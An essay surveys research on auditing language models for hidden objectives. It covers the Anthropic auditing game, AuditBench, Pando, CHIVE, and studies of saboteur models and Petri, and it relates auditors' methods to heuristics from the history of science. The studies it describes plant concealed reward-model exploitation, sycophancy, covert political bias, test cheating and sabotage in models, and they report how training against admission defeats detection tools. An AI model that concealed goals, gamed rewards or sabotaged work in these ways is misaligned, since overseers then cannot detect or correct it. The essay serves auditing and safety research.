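Researchers who plant an objective in a model know what it is, so they can score other people's hypotheses about it. They can also repeat an investigation hundreds of times with different tools and count the failures as well as the successes. This method most resembles writing a program, which is one of Darden's four ways of testing a strategy.

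The studies of planted objectives compare tools for examining a model, not heuristics for generating hypotheses about it. But their accounts also show how researchers reached some of the correct hypotheses, and several of the steps resemble heuristics from the history of biology. The researchers did not describe their work in these terms, so the resemblances are an interpretation.

### The 2025 auditing game

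In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. Their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, calls this an auditing game. The model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model gives high scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, a chatbot can raise its score by adding that feature.

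In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films or add a country's population in brackets. Then they trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The original model went through the same stages, with reinforcement learning as part of the second.

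The finished model also exploited the five biases it had read about but never practised. A collection of separate habits would not have extended to them, so this is good evidence that the training had planted something more general. That generality also made the game hard, because an investigator would notice oddities such as chocolate in unsuitable recipes and needless decimal places, and each suggests its own small hypothesis, but the right one has to explain them all.

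*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. The replication suggests how such features could help. Among the 20 features most active at the point where the model's answers begin, one responded when the model exploited various biases, for example by recommending a film or encouraging people to vote. It also responded to the training documents that described the biases. A researcher would hope to find this kind of shared component by tracing many outputs back.

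However, the researchers who found this feature already knew the objective. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an investigator who relied on its usual meaning might have ignored it. The replication does not show whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the objective.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how they did. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, it won 42% of the time. Extra attempts could account for much of that gain. If four agents each have an independent 13% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds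 is

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

although something must still pick out the right hypothesis from the wrong ones. Pooling is a crude remedy for settling too early, the same weakness that research on human reasoning has found.

Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' wins. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it in conversation. This resembles forward chaining, because the agent reasoned from something active inside the model to the behaviour it should produce. The data search is less promising for finding unplanned goals, because the training data need not contain documents that describe them. Anthropic developed the agents on this same game, so their success rates may be too high.

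### AuditBench

A single model is a weak basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

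The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could always chat with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the agent kept a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

Three of the tools make the model produce text outside its usual role. In text completion, the model continues a passage that is not part of a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer and the model finishes it. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and returns the results.

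| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated system that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

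The scaffolded tools did best partly because the agent made poor use of the plain ones. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding supplies varied inputs that the agent would otherwise have to think up, much as Lederberg's systematic scan makes researchers consider values they would have skipped.

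The other reason is that the researchers planted some of the behaviours by training on documents, and a model trained this way is likely to reveal its behaviour when continuing a document. On these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker training against admitting the behaviour and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Much of its success probably came from recovering the text that had planted the behaviour.

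The training method made a large difference whatever tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against admission, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger. Tools that read or change a model's activations helped with the easiest group, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the average by almost four percentage points.

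### From evidence to a hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, using a judge that had been told what the behaviour was. Some tools produced good evidence that did not help the agent. They write that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, but "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is ..."

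Two failures illustrate this. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly that, but the agent called it sycophancy, a known type of behaviour that roughly fitted, and missed the gradual increase that distinguished this one.

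Ready-made hypotheses can also displace better ones. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's results, the agent found the model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs without them. But it found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs with the results, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. A catalogue of known types of goal could have the same effect on a researcher.

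Two of the successes are described in enough detail to identify the step that mattered. The first involves a model that is sceptical about regulating AI. On one version of the model, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so they showed the agent which topic to investigate but not how the model behaved on it. The agent then asked about AI policy until it could say that the model was biased against regulation specifically when the subject was AI. That step resembles redescribing the phenomenon more exactly. The features were not essential, since the agent also found the answer in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion.

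The second is the model that praises the work of Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested whether the employer mattered by changing only which AI company the user worked for. It identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. None of the tools that use activations helped. The agent's approach is close to tracing back from an output, because the imagined users reflected conversations in the training data.

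### When a model does not explain itself

A tool may seem to reveal a hidden behaviour that the model would have explained if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what a tool reveals from what the model would explain. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. The rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of the ten named fields in each case, such as colour and horsepower. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

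For each model, an agent saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It then proposed a rule, which a second language model used to predict the decisions in 90 other cases.

| What the agent had besides the ten cases | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
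| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

These averages are uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were correct and was slightly worse than nothing when they were false. Otherwise, the only tools that helped were gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of them. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The gradient method estimates how sensitive this difference is to a small change in field i:

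importance of field i = size of ∂Δ/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the numerical form in which the network receives the field. A field can be prominent in the activations and still have an importance near zero, if changing it would not affect the decision.

Zhong and colleagues measured what each tool's scores depended on across 80 models with known answers. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, after allowing for which field it was and what value it had. For the logit lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into words, membership in the rule accounted for about 2% and the field's identity for 47%. The logit lens mostly revealed which fields the model had read, which again shows that information can be readable in a model without being used.

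For rules with four fields, relevance patching made the agent much better at naming the relevant fields, but no method predicted more than 61% of decisions correctly. The agent also needed to know the rule's thresholds and the order of its tests, and ten cases were too few to work these out. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, it had located some of the parts without learning how they were organized.

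*Pando* also contains an indirect test of starting from a known type of mechanism. A simple program, with no language model and no access to the network, collected decision trees that fitted the ten cases and combined their predictions by vote. It correctly predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of decisions in the three conditions, about as many as the agent with gradients. The program had the advantage of being designed to look for the right type of rule, but it could also search far more rules than an agent would consider. The comparison therefore does not isolate the value of knowing the type, but it suggests that this knowledge can help as much as information from inside the network.

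The agents in *Pando* could not choose their own cases, so they could not follow up on what they had just seen with a new question. In AuditBench, that was often the useful step.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In all of these tests, the planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of its representations. A goal that emerged over long and varied training might be more diffuse.

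*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to ordinary prompts, looks for something unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 experiments that each edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 responses that the code randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after CHIVE renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

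Karvonen and colleagues then showed an agent the original conversation and one proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoder features or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved the predictions, although all had helped investigators find planted behaviours. The result was the same with agents from three companies. An AI system also spent a night trying to improve how agents used the tools, without success.

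The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but the agent could generally see these in the conversation already. It needed the connection between them, which one tool's output stated explicitly in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours will carry over. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer representations. The agents also had to judge hypotheses that CHIVE had already proposed, and a tool that doesn't help with judging hypotheses might still help generate new ones.

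CHIVE itself may be the more encouraging result. It produced thousands of explanations by editing prompts, without looking inside the models, for about one or two dollars each. Its method resembles Cook's, since each experiment changes one thing that might matter, and a failed guess leads to another. It also records promising hypotheses that failed, and historians of science rarely have such records. But Karvonen and colleagues do not assume that the final explanations are correct. Editing a prompt can also show what triggers a behaviour without showing what in the network produces it.

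### How the training affects the test

Even among planted behaviours, the tools' success depends on how the researchers planted them. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the method that made one quirk easiest to find often did not make another easiest to find.

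Szablewski and colleagues designed one of the seven methods to be more realistic by altering the data in an earlier stage of training, rather than adding the quirk to a finished model. Models made this way were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the original ones. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the original models but only 16.3% for these copies, possibly because the special training texts have an unnatural style that leaves marks in the original model, while a copy learns only from the original's ordinary answers.

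Zhong and colleagues argue that even if simple planted rules are unrealistically easy to find, negative results are informative when positive ones are not, because a tool that fails on a simple rule is unlikely to succeed on something harder. This is reasonable if planting a behaviour only makes it easier to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason to doubt that. They found that the training had damaged many of the test models, including 80 they examined from *Pando*, whose written reasoning had become noticeably different from the original model's. When they retrained these models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most where the models' general abilities had recovered most. Some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando* may therefore be due to damaged models.

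Wang and colleagues suggest repairing such models by averaging their weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

In one model with a planted bias about patients' ages, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, and moving towards the original model restored medical accuracy. But models that performed better were not always easier to interpret. One tool revealed more about a planted race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less was detectable about a planted gender bias in models that were better at conversation. These relationships are all correlations, so nobody can yet use them to correct a tool's score.

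The best available response is to test on models trained in many different ways, as AuditBench began to do and Szablewski and colleagues recommend. Any trial of heuristics needs the same variety, because a list of heuristics that helped teams on one model might suit only the traces left by that model's training method.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

The investigators in the auditing game and AuditBench also knew there was something to find. A researcher studying an ordinary model does not know whether there is, and has to decide whether an oddity is a sign of a goal.

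Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, partly answer this objection. They gave an auditor five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. The auditor had to decide which models were saboteurs from about 2,100 automatically generated test conversations per model. Within two hours he classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two, although the other two also behaved badly at times.

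The automated system's reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour, so in effect he started from the anomalies. But he already knew that the possible goal was sabotage, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it. The experiment shows that an auditor can avoid false alarms when checking for a known type of goal, but it does not show that he would have thought of an unfamiliar one.

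Small differences in what an auditor knows can change the result of an audit considerably. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for three kinds of misbehaviour in AI coding agents. In Petri, one model invents a situation to test another, and other models score the behaviour from 1 to 10. Slater and colleagues gave some of the auditing models a real codebase as inspiration, and gave others records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark.

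Both additions changed the scores for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. The codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs already had scores near the minimum. The records raised the scores of all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Neither addition had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

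When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, most of the increase remained, so the records were probably not what helped most. A short description of a type of situation helped nearly as much as evidence about the particular model, which resembles the benefit of starting from a schema. But the effect disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

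This complicates any trial of the heuristics with AI investigators. A list of heuristics is additional context, and an investigator might do better because one example in it happens to resemble the planted objective. A fair comparison group would receive a text of similar length with similar examples but no advice on forming hypotheses.
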